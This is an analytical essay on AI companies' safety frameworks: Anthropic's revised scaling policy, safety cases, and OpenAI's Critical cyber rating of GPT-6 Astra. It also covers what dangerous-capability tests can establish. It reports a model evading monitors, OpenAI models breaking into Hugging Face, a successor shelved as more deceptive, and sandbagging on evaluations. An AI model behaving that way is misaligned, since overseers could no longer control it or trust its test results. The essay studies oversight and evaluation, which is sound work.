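Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks later. In the current version, 3.4, of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), Anthropic explains that it had found listing the controls future models would need "overly rigid". The policy still has capability thresholds, which cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. None of them is specifically about cyberattacks, the area in which OpenAI classified Astra as Critical.

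Anthropic now recommends that any developer in the industry whose model crosses one of these thresholds make a "strong argument" about a stated danger. For known biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the model as customers or steal it. Anthropic lists measures that the argument will probably need, such as restrictions that users can't reliably get around, but a developer can propose others. Anthropic promises a more modest set of plans for itself, such as keeping its protections against known biological weapons at least as strong as they are now.

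Anthropic presents its own arguments in its recurring Risk Reports. For each threat, a report must present the evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards, and assess the remaining risk. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk, and disclose noteworthy cases in which the company departed from the safeguards it described last time. This last requirement improves on system cards, because a company that writes a new card for each model can drop an old promise without saying so.

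Anthropic doesn't publish these reports with each new model, though it promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. An ordinary release can therefore rely on an argument that is several months old. Anthropic changed the timing again in July, so that a report describes its models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. The company wants the reports to be thorough enough to stay useful for months, and staff had needed to add last-minute developments.

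Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who can check the full argument. Anthropic used to share the unredacted report with all staff who have ordinary clearance. It now has to share it with at least 200 employees, and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. The change is understandable because the company is growing and some of the information is very sensitive. But a written argument is only better than a level if well-informed people can challenge it.

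### The changed pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3 replaced that commitment with promises that depend on what other companies are doing.

Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument. It must then at least match their overall protection before continuing. Neither commitment applies if one careless company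 has a comparable model. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and writes that it would strongly consider doing so.

Anthropic's reason is that it can't control the total risk from AI by itself. If it stopped while less careful developers kept going, they would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet and says it is preparing for the possibility.

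*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defends the change on balance. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow in practice, though the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic behaves and how its rivals react. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the company broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. These views can both be right, since a promise that Anthropic was never going to keep gave false comfort, but people planned around it because Anthropic had offered it as a commitment.

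Anthropic could have kept the old rule and added a narrow exception for when rivals are careless, as METR proposed in 2023. Under METR's version, a developer stops unless it invokes the exception, whereas Anthropic's new rule lets it continue unless one of two fairly unusual situations arises. Anthropic kept some of the disclosure that METR wanted. If it judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high and relies on rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with them and describe what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. In that case it may also need the approval of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

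The new promises also rely on a level. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated research. It crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI could plausibly have doubled the pace of progress in AI itself in a way that seems likely to lead to still more acceleration. Anthropic illustrates doubling with a year in which companies train with three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, that year would contain two years of ordinary progress, so the gain would be 81-fold.

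In July Anthropic decided that the second test isn't met if AI tools only offset a slowdown that has other causes. This is reasonable, since progress might well continue at a steady rate in that case. But someone now has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its commitments to delay depend on this threshold, and so does its only automatic requirement for a full outside review, which applies when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Anthropic moved away from levels partly because they required subjective judgements, but its firmest promises depend on one of the hardest levels to judge.

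### Google DeepMind's two assessments

Google DeepMind uses both levels and arguments, since a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level needs a safety case. According to Samadi, its staff first assess the inherent risk, which is the risk a model would pose without safeguards, and then the residual risk once safeguards are in place.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unprotected model would help criminals carry out 20 serious break-ins a year and that safeguards would prevent 90% of them. The inherent risk is 20 break-ins a year and the residual risk is two. A capability level mostly reflects the inherent risk, but victims care about the residual risk. That depends on the 90% estimate, which a written argument should justify.

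Google DeepMind therefore uses the level to decide when it must write a safety case, and uses the safety case to decide whether the model is safe enough. This seems better than using either alone, because the company can't avoid writing the safety case by declaring the model harmless in general terms. However, outsiders may not see much of the safety case. Google DeepMind publishes model cards and reports on its framework, but it reserves some disclosures for governments or other organisations when a model poses a serious public danger that it hasn't dealt with.

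### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI kept its levels and added safety cases beside them. In its September 2026 guidelines, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. During this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for its results, and the model can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

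The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring during that one stage of training, not later use of the model by staff or customers. OpenAI wants developers to remove training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own test environments to find gaps, and store records of the models' actions where nobody can alter them. It also wants them to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress. OpenAI's version of a written argument therefore still contains fixed thresholds, though they are narrower and more technical than High or Critical.

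In thezvi's summary of the guidelines, staff write dissents by imagining how a run might go wrong, and the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist must approve the run. thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff to the approvers, so that a single layer of management doesn't hold every veto. He would also count a model's failed attempt to do something forbidden as an incident. He thinks that doing everything on its list would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

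He has a point, because a safety argument needs more than a list of precautions. According to the UK Institute, OpenAI would also have to define a safe training run and explain why these precautions are enough to achieve one. Otherwise, a reviewer can check whether staff took each precaution but not whether they left out an important one.

In November, OpenAI described how its safety argument changes as a model moves from research to use by staff and then to public release. During training, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of isolation. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Each move requires a safety review, and the company acknowledges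 that its new requirements slow its releases.

ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post, describes a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That supports the claim that staff can halt a model once they know something is wrong, but it doesn't show that they will notice in time. A safety case would require the company to support those two claims separately, which is one of the method's main advantages over a general assurance that the company's models are under control.

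### What readers gain and lose

A reader who disagrees with a safety case can identify the step that fails, instead of having to reject the whole verdict as they would with a level. In the hospital example, the reviewer accepted the list of steps, the test and the log, and objected only to the number of attempts, which the company could then fix. A company can also use a written case to explain doubts that a level can't express, as Anthropic did when it admitted how subjective its verdict on Opus 4.6 was.

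But an argument doesn't give the public a clear limit that a company can be shown to have broken. If OpenAI released a Critical model without safeguards, any newspaper could explain the scandal, but it would be harder to explain that Anthropic had released a model even though one step of its argument was weaker than it claimed.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported several breaches, including completing a set of evaluations three days late. It could report this because the policy required evaluations every three months. A breach would be harder to identify if the policy only required a "strong argument".

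Defenders of written arguments can cite the same episode. Anthropic believed that the extra three days had allowed better testing and that the breaches posed minimal risk. If so, a sensible decision counted as a breach under the fixed rule. The new policy also keeps some requirements that outsiders can check, such as the three-to-six-month interval between Risk Reports. But these requirements concern the timing of documents, so a company could meet every deadline while its models became more dangerous.

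A more serious objection is that people who write safety cases usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that its writers had missed the danger that caused the fire, largely because everyone assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. They had also left open about 40% of the hazards they did identify. He recommended calling such documents "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers.

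AI companies are even more prone to this problem because they have less experience with the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by the safety-assurance researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan, criticises AI developers and the researchers they draw on for misunderstanding what safety cases are for. It urges them to adopt methods that older industries developed for analysing hazards. The UK AI Security Institute, which favours safety cases, accepts that nobody yet knows the best way to write one for an advanced AI system.

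Supporters reply that a bad safety case is easier to expose than a bad level. Haddon-Cave did trace the mistakes through the Nimrod documents, but only after the crash. British oil companies must get a regulator to accept their safety cases before they operate, but no AI company faces an equivalent requirement. Anthropic largely concedes this point, writing that developers will disagree about what makes a good argument and that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

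### Acceptable risk as an unstated threshold

Every safety case ends with someone accepting or refusing the risk that remains, so some amount of risk must be too much. Suppose a company estimates three models' yearly chances of contributing to a catastrophe at one in 100,000, one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. If it releases the first two and withholds the third, its limit lies between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, even if nobody wrote it down. If it releases all three, outsiders know only that it tolerates a risk of at least one in 1,000.

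"Acceptable residual risk" is therefore a threshold without a number, and a reader who worked out how much risk Anthropic had accepted in one report couldn't assume that the same limit would apply in the next. Anthropic asks whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and it estimates both, so it may accept more risk from a more useful model. It may also take rivals' models into account, in which case the acceptable risk can rise when a competitor behaves badly.

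Defenders answer that benefits should count, and that any number would be a guess presented as a measurement. They are right about the number for now. But Britain's nuclear regulators, who also weigh safety against cost, do so only when the risk is below a fixed limit that no benefit to the operator can override.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes standard risk management as a process in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning and only later compares its findings with them. A company that decides what risk is acceptable while it writes the safety argument for a finished model reverses that order.

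A safety case needs a precise claim, so the method's supporters have a reason to object to a vague one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, which is precise only if someone has defined "unacceptable". The definition doesn't have to include a probability. Before testing begins, a company could write that it will withhold a model if any outside tester, given a month, gets it to carry out a complete attack on a practice hospital network despite the safeguards. Everyone could then see whether the company had followed its rule.

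## Whether a classification changes what a company does

A company can publish a risk classification and still carry on as planned. Evidence that the classification mattered would be a delay, restriction or added safeguard that the company wouldn't otherwise have accepted. For example, a company might rate a model High and list ten protections in its system card. If it had already built all ten for the previous model, the rating didn't lead it to add any of them.

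Nobody can observe the same launch without the classification, so outsiders have to infer its effect. They can check dates, because a pause that began before the classification probably had some other cause. They can also compare similar models that were classified differently, and look for models that a company held back when no classification required it. OpenAI and Anthropic have classified enough models since May 2025 to allow such comparisons, but too few to make them conclusive.

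### GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official says the company volunteered its plans to delay the release. The report adds that this might be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

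The framework's rule on halting development at Critical seems to require more than this, since some training and testing of Astra continued in August under the new controls. OpenAI could answer that it had only failed to rule out Critical, and that it announced stricter controls along with the warning. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, in the same post in which it declared the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra was therefore never officially rated Critical while OpenAI considered its safeguards inadequate, so nobody has seen what the company would do with a model in that position.

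OpenAI based the rating partly on laboratory attacks described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company's security experts asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system and exploit them. The experts supervised but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, though the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

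Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. But Astra didn't succeed against any fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to hardened targets, so a company that wanted to stop at High could have cited this result. That makes Astra's Critical rating better evidence of good faith than if every test had supported it.

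OpenAI then had to judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private companies tried to get past the protections, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI also added a system that monitors Astra's reasoning and actions during customer use and can pause or end a conversation. The leadership decided the safeguards were enough after the usual internal review, which drew on details that the public version leaves out.

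The published evidence also includes reasons to hesitate about releasing Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the company's monitors. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, described Astra as a model with dangerous cyber abilities that researchers couldn't understand or confidently control. OpenAI answered that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules in its alignment tests. The framework doesn't state how reliable monitoring has to be, so the company could report that monitoring had become harder and still approve the release.

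OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Selected organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI accepted that these limits would block some legitimate defensive work.

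Those 27 days don't measure the delay, because OpenAI hadn't announced a launch date. The rating may have delayed Astra by about three weeks if OpenAI had planned to release it in mid-August, or by very little if it had planned on September all along.

### The rating and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, weeks before the warning about Astra. Astra wasn't involved, but the two events led to overlapping changes, so not all of them resulted from the rating.

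| What OpenAI did | When | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the break-in | The break-in |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | Announced 18 August | Mainly the break-in |
| Held back its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Both |
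| Paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements | From 7 August | The rating |
| Monitored every use of Astra with tools inside the company | After 7 August | The rating |
| Monitored customers' use of Astra for misaligned behaviour | From 3 September | Both |
| Limited advanced cyber work to approved users | From 3 September | The rating, though High models already had similar limits |

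The two-week training pause was probably more a response to the break-in than to a risk rating, though it looks like the strongest evidence that ratings matter. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its systems. Neither of its posts about the pause gives a start or end date, so the pause may have begun well before the warning about Astra. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that week that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", as Axios reported on the day of the warning.

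According to its system card for Astra, OpenAI first introduced strict controls to fix weaknesses that the break-in had exposed, then strengthened them when it found that Astra might be Critical. But in August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also noted that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at Critical. OpenAI has an obvious reason to prefer its August account, which makes the safeguards look like compliance with its policy rather than repairs after a break-in.

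The rating's clearest effect was on monitoring. OpenAI's new monitoring system already covered reinforcement learning and tests with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August, OpenAI extended it to every other use of Astra with tools, citing the finding about Astra. This increased the cost of monitoring.

OpenAI next released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September and rated both High in cybersecurity. According to the OpenAI system card, they received the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. If the break-in alone had caused the extra protections around Astra, these models should have received them too, because OpenAI released them later. But Astra was also the most capable of the three, and a careful company might have given it more protection even without a rating system.

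The limits on customers changed less than the announcement suggested. OpenAI tested how often its models would complete tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of a software flaw. Security professionals use these demonstrations to see which flaws are serious, but criminals can use them in attacks.

| Model | Rating | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 5% | 90% |
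| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 2.4% | 92% |

Ordinary customers can't use most of this ability, and the same was true of GPT-5.6 Sol. Moving from High to Critical changed OpenAI's internal security, its monitoring and the model's resistance to trickery more than it changed what ordinary customers could do.

### Earlier ratings

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it had not applied to a model before. It did so because it couldn't rule out that the model could give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it hadn't established that the model could. It added filters to block such help and tighter security to make the model's weights harder to steal. On the same day it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2, so public pressure or a change of mood at the company can't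 explain the difference in protection. About a week earlier, however, Anthropic had made ASL-3 somewhat easier to meet by excluding theft by sophisticated insiders from its security standard.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. The threshold was already affecting the company by then, so counting only the changes made after the rating would miss some of its effect. In June, OpenAI had described the safeguards, expert advice and security controls it was preparing because its models were getting close to High.

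OpenAI has also kept the biology rating and the safeguards that come with it for more than a year, even though the safeguards cost money and sometimes get in the way of legitimate biologists. These drawbacks gave the company a reason to look for evidence that would let it drop the rating. It gave the same rating to later models in the GPT-5 series and then to Astra, whose system card still describes it as a precaution and mentions that laboratory studies might overturn it.

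OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, to a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It gave the rating because the model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's warning tests, which covered hacking competitions, flaws in web applications and complete attacks on a simulated network. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had done equally well in the hacking competitions and scored 87% on web applications, against 90% for the new one. OpenAI had kept the older model below High because it didn't perform consistently enough.

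That small difference brought in a new set of safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, describes monitors that look for suspicious requests and send the riskiest ones to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. A company that added protection gradually as its models improved would have treated two such similar models much alike, so the sudden change suggests that crossing the threshold prompted the new safeguards. The evidence is weaker because outsiders don't know whether the safeguards were already due to launch that month.

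Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 fits the pattern less well. Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations because it could find software vulnerabilities by itself, according to the online news site Claw Times. But Anthropic's policy has no threshold specifically for cyberattacks, so no cyber rating obliged it to hold the model back. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares Anthropic's decision with OpenAI's later handling of Astra.

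Mythos Preview was also more restricted than Astra. Ordinary customers were due to get a protected version of Astra within days of its launch, whereas Anthropic waited until June to release a safer version of Mythos. Anthropic, which did not have the relevant threshold, therefore accepted a tighter restriction than OpenAI, which had given Astra the highest rating available. OpenAI might have imposed similar limits on Astra without that rating.

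### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity. Its framework requires models with that rating to have protections against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those protections. If the accusation is correct, OpenAI may have broken California's SB 53 by departing from its own framework.

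OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra protections were needed only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. Its tests hadn't shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI had set out this interpretation in the model's system card.

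OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a misaligned model that loses track of its task after a few minutes can do less damage than one that can keep going for days. But OpenAI published the clarification alongside the model that benefited from it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the original wording perfectly clear, and The Midas Project argued that even if it wasn't, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

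OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability, so it treated the model as High. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, but it accepted the results of substitute tests and treated the model as lacking that ability. Elsewhere, the system card says the model can make "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". This doesn't prove that the model had the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant, but it makes it harder to see why the company was cautious about cyber capability and not about autonomy.

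California's attorney general could have settled the legal question, but his office told Nolan it couldn't comment on possible investigations or confirm that there were any. OpenAI has at least kept to its reading of the framework. In September, the system card for Astra gave both the model's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously as reasons the framework required safeguards inside the company.

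The safeguards in dispute turned out to matter. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring had concentrated on the internal uses it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The Midas Project's complaint was about a different model, GPT-5.3-Codex, so the break-in doesn't show that the complaint was right. But the break-in suggests that OpenAI should have paid more attention to misaligned behaviour in February than it did under its reading of its framework.

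### Models released without their safety documents

A rating does little to restrain a company that decides a model doesn't need one, or that publishes its reasoning only after people have started using the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson explained that it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI was advertising that GPT-4.1 did better than some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

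OpenAI may well have been right that GPT-4.1 posed no new danger. A company that releases many small updates can't write a long report about each one, and readers would soon stop looking at them. But calling GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" is also a judgement about risk, and OpenAI gave a journalist one sentence instead of publishing a set of tests.

Other documents were published only after release. OpenAI gave some subscribers its deep research tool at the beginning of February 2025 and published the system card more than three weeks later. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card in April. Both companies may have finished their safety tests before release and taken longer to write them up. A late document therefore doesn't prove that a company skipped a decision, but outsiders can't use it to challenge the decision before it takes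 effect.

These cases date from 2025, before California required large developers to publish safety information when they release a new frontier model. Since then, large developers that publish late have risked legal consequences as well as embarrassing headlines. OpenAI published the Astra card on the day of release and has since added a dated list of corrections.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company cited safety. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, but cancelled the release a day before its annual developer conference.

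OpenAI scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the dishonesty and overstepping that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, had described. The model had done worse than the previous version on two safety tests, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The news reports don't identify the tests, but they do mention that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools in unsafe ways.

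GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest known case of OpenAI giving up a product for safety reasons, and the company didn't attribute the decision to a capability rating. The model was probably at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, which OpenAI had rated Critical and released.

Defenders of ratings can still argue that Astra's rating raised the standard that the next model failed. When OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, it wrote that models with such cyber capabilities needed a "very high standard for alignment" as well as protections against criminals. The finding had also helped prompt OpenAI to introduce alignment tests that could block a model from use inside the company. This explanation is plausible, but Jain's published remarks don't mention the Critical rating, and the Hugging Face break-in would have given OpenAI the same reason to be strict.

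No one outside OpenAI can check how strictly it applied the standard, because the Preparedness Framework doesn't set a level of honesty that a model must reach before release. Jain described safety as involving a "trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*), and the company could have set a different threshold without breaking a published rule. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will sometimes make a real sacrifice for safety, but not that it would do so again for a similar model at a less convenient time.

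### What the pattern supports

Whenever a company gave a model a higher rating, it also announced added safeguards. Comparisons between similar models suggest that the rating caused some of these safeguards. Opus 4 received protections that Sonnet 4 didn't, a small improvement over its predecessor activated safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Astra got more monitoring than the models rated High that OpenAI released after it.

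There is much less evidence that a rating can keep a model off the market. Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra all went on sale. The companies held back Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, but no capability threshold clearly required them to. So far, ratings seem to have influenced how companies release models more than whether they do, as one would expect from OpenAI's current release rule.

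Publicity can't fully explain OpenAI's response to Astra's "Critical" rating. A company that only wanted attention could have announced the rating without pausing its researchers' work or paying to monitor every use of Astra with tools. A sceptic could still argue that the safeguards prove little, because a frightening rating is good advertising. A security company could take "Critical" to mean that Astra is the best tool it can buy, and restricted access makes the tool seem more valuable. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that not everyone takes the industry's warnings at face value, although some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive to talk less about doom, which suggests that they didn't think the warnings helped sales.

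Internal records could settle much of this. The most useful would be OpenAI's launch plan for Astra as of 5 August, including the intended date, the customers due to get access and the protections already scheduled. The rating had little effect if that plan already included a September launch, restricted cyber features and the new monitoring, but a large effect if the plan gave an August date and none of those protections.

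Requests that managers had previously refused would be even more revealing. Suppose the safety team asked in May for monitoring of every use of the company's strongest models, and the leadership refused because of the cost. If the leadership then approved that monitoring for Astra on 7 August and cited the Critical finding, the rating almost certainly changed its mind. A log of when and why each project was paused would separate the effects of the rating from those of the break-in.

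For GPT-5.3-Codex, the important record is the earliest document in which someone at OpenAI wrote that the misalignment safeguards depended on long-range autonomy. If that document was written before the cyber tests, OpenAI was probably applying the rule as it already understood it, but The Midas Project has a much better case if the document was written after the model passed all three. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the important records are those showing when staff set the required scores on the two tests, and any note of how far below those scores a model could fall and still go on sale.

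The records that would matter most are those about models that a company rated just below a threshold, because a bias towards release would show there. OpenAI's files on GPT-5.2-Codex should show how many times staff repeated the tests, what they did after a high score, and whether anyone in the Safety Advisory Group argued for a High rating.

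## What the tests behind a classification can establish

Testers usually check whether a model is dangerous by giving it a dangerous task, or a safe imitation of one. The model passes if it can't do the task. OpenAI treats such results as only a lower bound on a model's ability, and the task may also have little to do with the harm the testers were worried about. Companies rely on passes when they place a model below a threshold, so readers need some idea of how often these tests miss a dangerous model.

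### How a dangerous model can pass

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much elicitation can affect a test result. In one test the model had to speed up a piece of machine-learning code, and Anthropic counted a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours of an expert's work. The model ran inside a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and try again. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 made the code 427 times faster. With the standard scaffold it achieved less than half that speedup, which put it below the 300-fold mark.

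Outside testers have a similar problem when they lack the maker's own tools. Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on a set of command-line tasks, and the model scored 57.5% with a general-purpose scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's. Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough to escape notice, but concluded that the test had brought out too little of the model's ability for the result to be trusted much. The company had no other test of that ability ready.

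Test questions that appear in a model's training data usually raise its scores. Anthropic filtered the training data for Claude Opus 4.5 to remove documents that matched test questions exactly or closely, but still found reworded questions and answers from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. On one question, the model calculated 27,903 + 32,768 = 60,671 and then gave the answer as 237, which was correct and which it had probably memorised.

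A model that has memorised a test of dangerous knowledge will look more capable than it is, which leads to a false alarm. Memorisation can also lead to a false pass. If the training data included a published test of honesty, the model may give the answers testers want without behaving honestly elsewhere. Testers who suspect memorisation may also dismiss a high score that reflects real capability.

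Some models may do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. In one such test, the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model included the suspicion that it was in "a test scenario".

Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6 by having another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests. Researchers reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit sandbagging. They also compared successive versions of Opus 4.6 on about 200 tasks to check whether later versions hid abilities that earlier ones had shown. Scores dropped clearly on eight tasks. Anthropic could explain six of the drops, three of which occurred because the later versions refused, and after a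 brief look it attributed the other two to harmless variation. It concedes that such a check could easily miss subtle sandbagging if the model never wrote about it. Anthropic also disclosed that staff short of time had used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that was testing it, which it considered a risk, but not a significant one for this model.

To find out how often such checks fail, researchers need models they know are sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which a red team trains five models, some to underperform on particular tests and the rest as decoys that perform normally but look suspicious. A blue team must then identify the sandbaggers and the tasks they underperform on, and give its confidence in each judgement. Because the red team knows which models are sandbagging, the exercise can measure a miss rate. However, that rate applies to models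 deliberately trained to sandbag, and a model that learned to do so in ordinary training might show different signs.

A company's tests can also be thorough but measure the wrong thing. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that many cyber thresholds rely solely on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are only weakly linked to evidence about real attacks. Meta, for instance, treats professional-level performance in hacking competitions as the warning sign that a model could take over a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. But competition organisers plant a flaw for contestants to find, while a company's network may have no such flaw and may have a security team watching it.

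### What a pass is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company estimates, before testing, that its new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, meaning above a threshold. The table shows the results for 1,000 such models under two versions of the company's test. The thorough version misses 20% of dangerous models, and the hasty version misses 60%. Both wrongly flag 10% of safe models.

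| | Thorough test | Hasty test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Safe models that pass | 810 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| All models that pass | 830 | 870 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 2.4% | 6.9% |

The general formula is:

chance of danger after a pass = (prior × miss rate) ÷ [prior × miss rate + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

For the thorough test, that gives (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.024.

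Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 100 units of harm, and that safeguards work perfectly but have drawbacks equivalent to 5 units of harm. Safeguards are then worth using whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5 ÷ 100, or 5%. The company can release the model without them if it passed the thorough test, but not if it passed the hasty one. If the company reported only that "the model passed our test", readers couldn't tell which decision the result supported.

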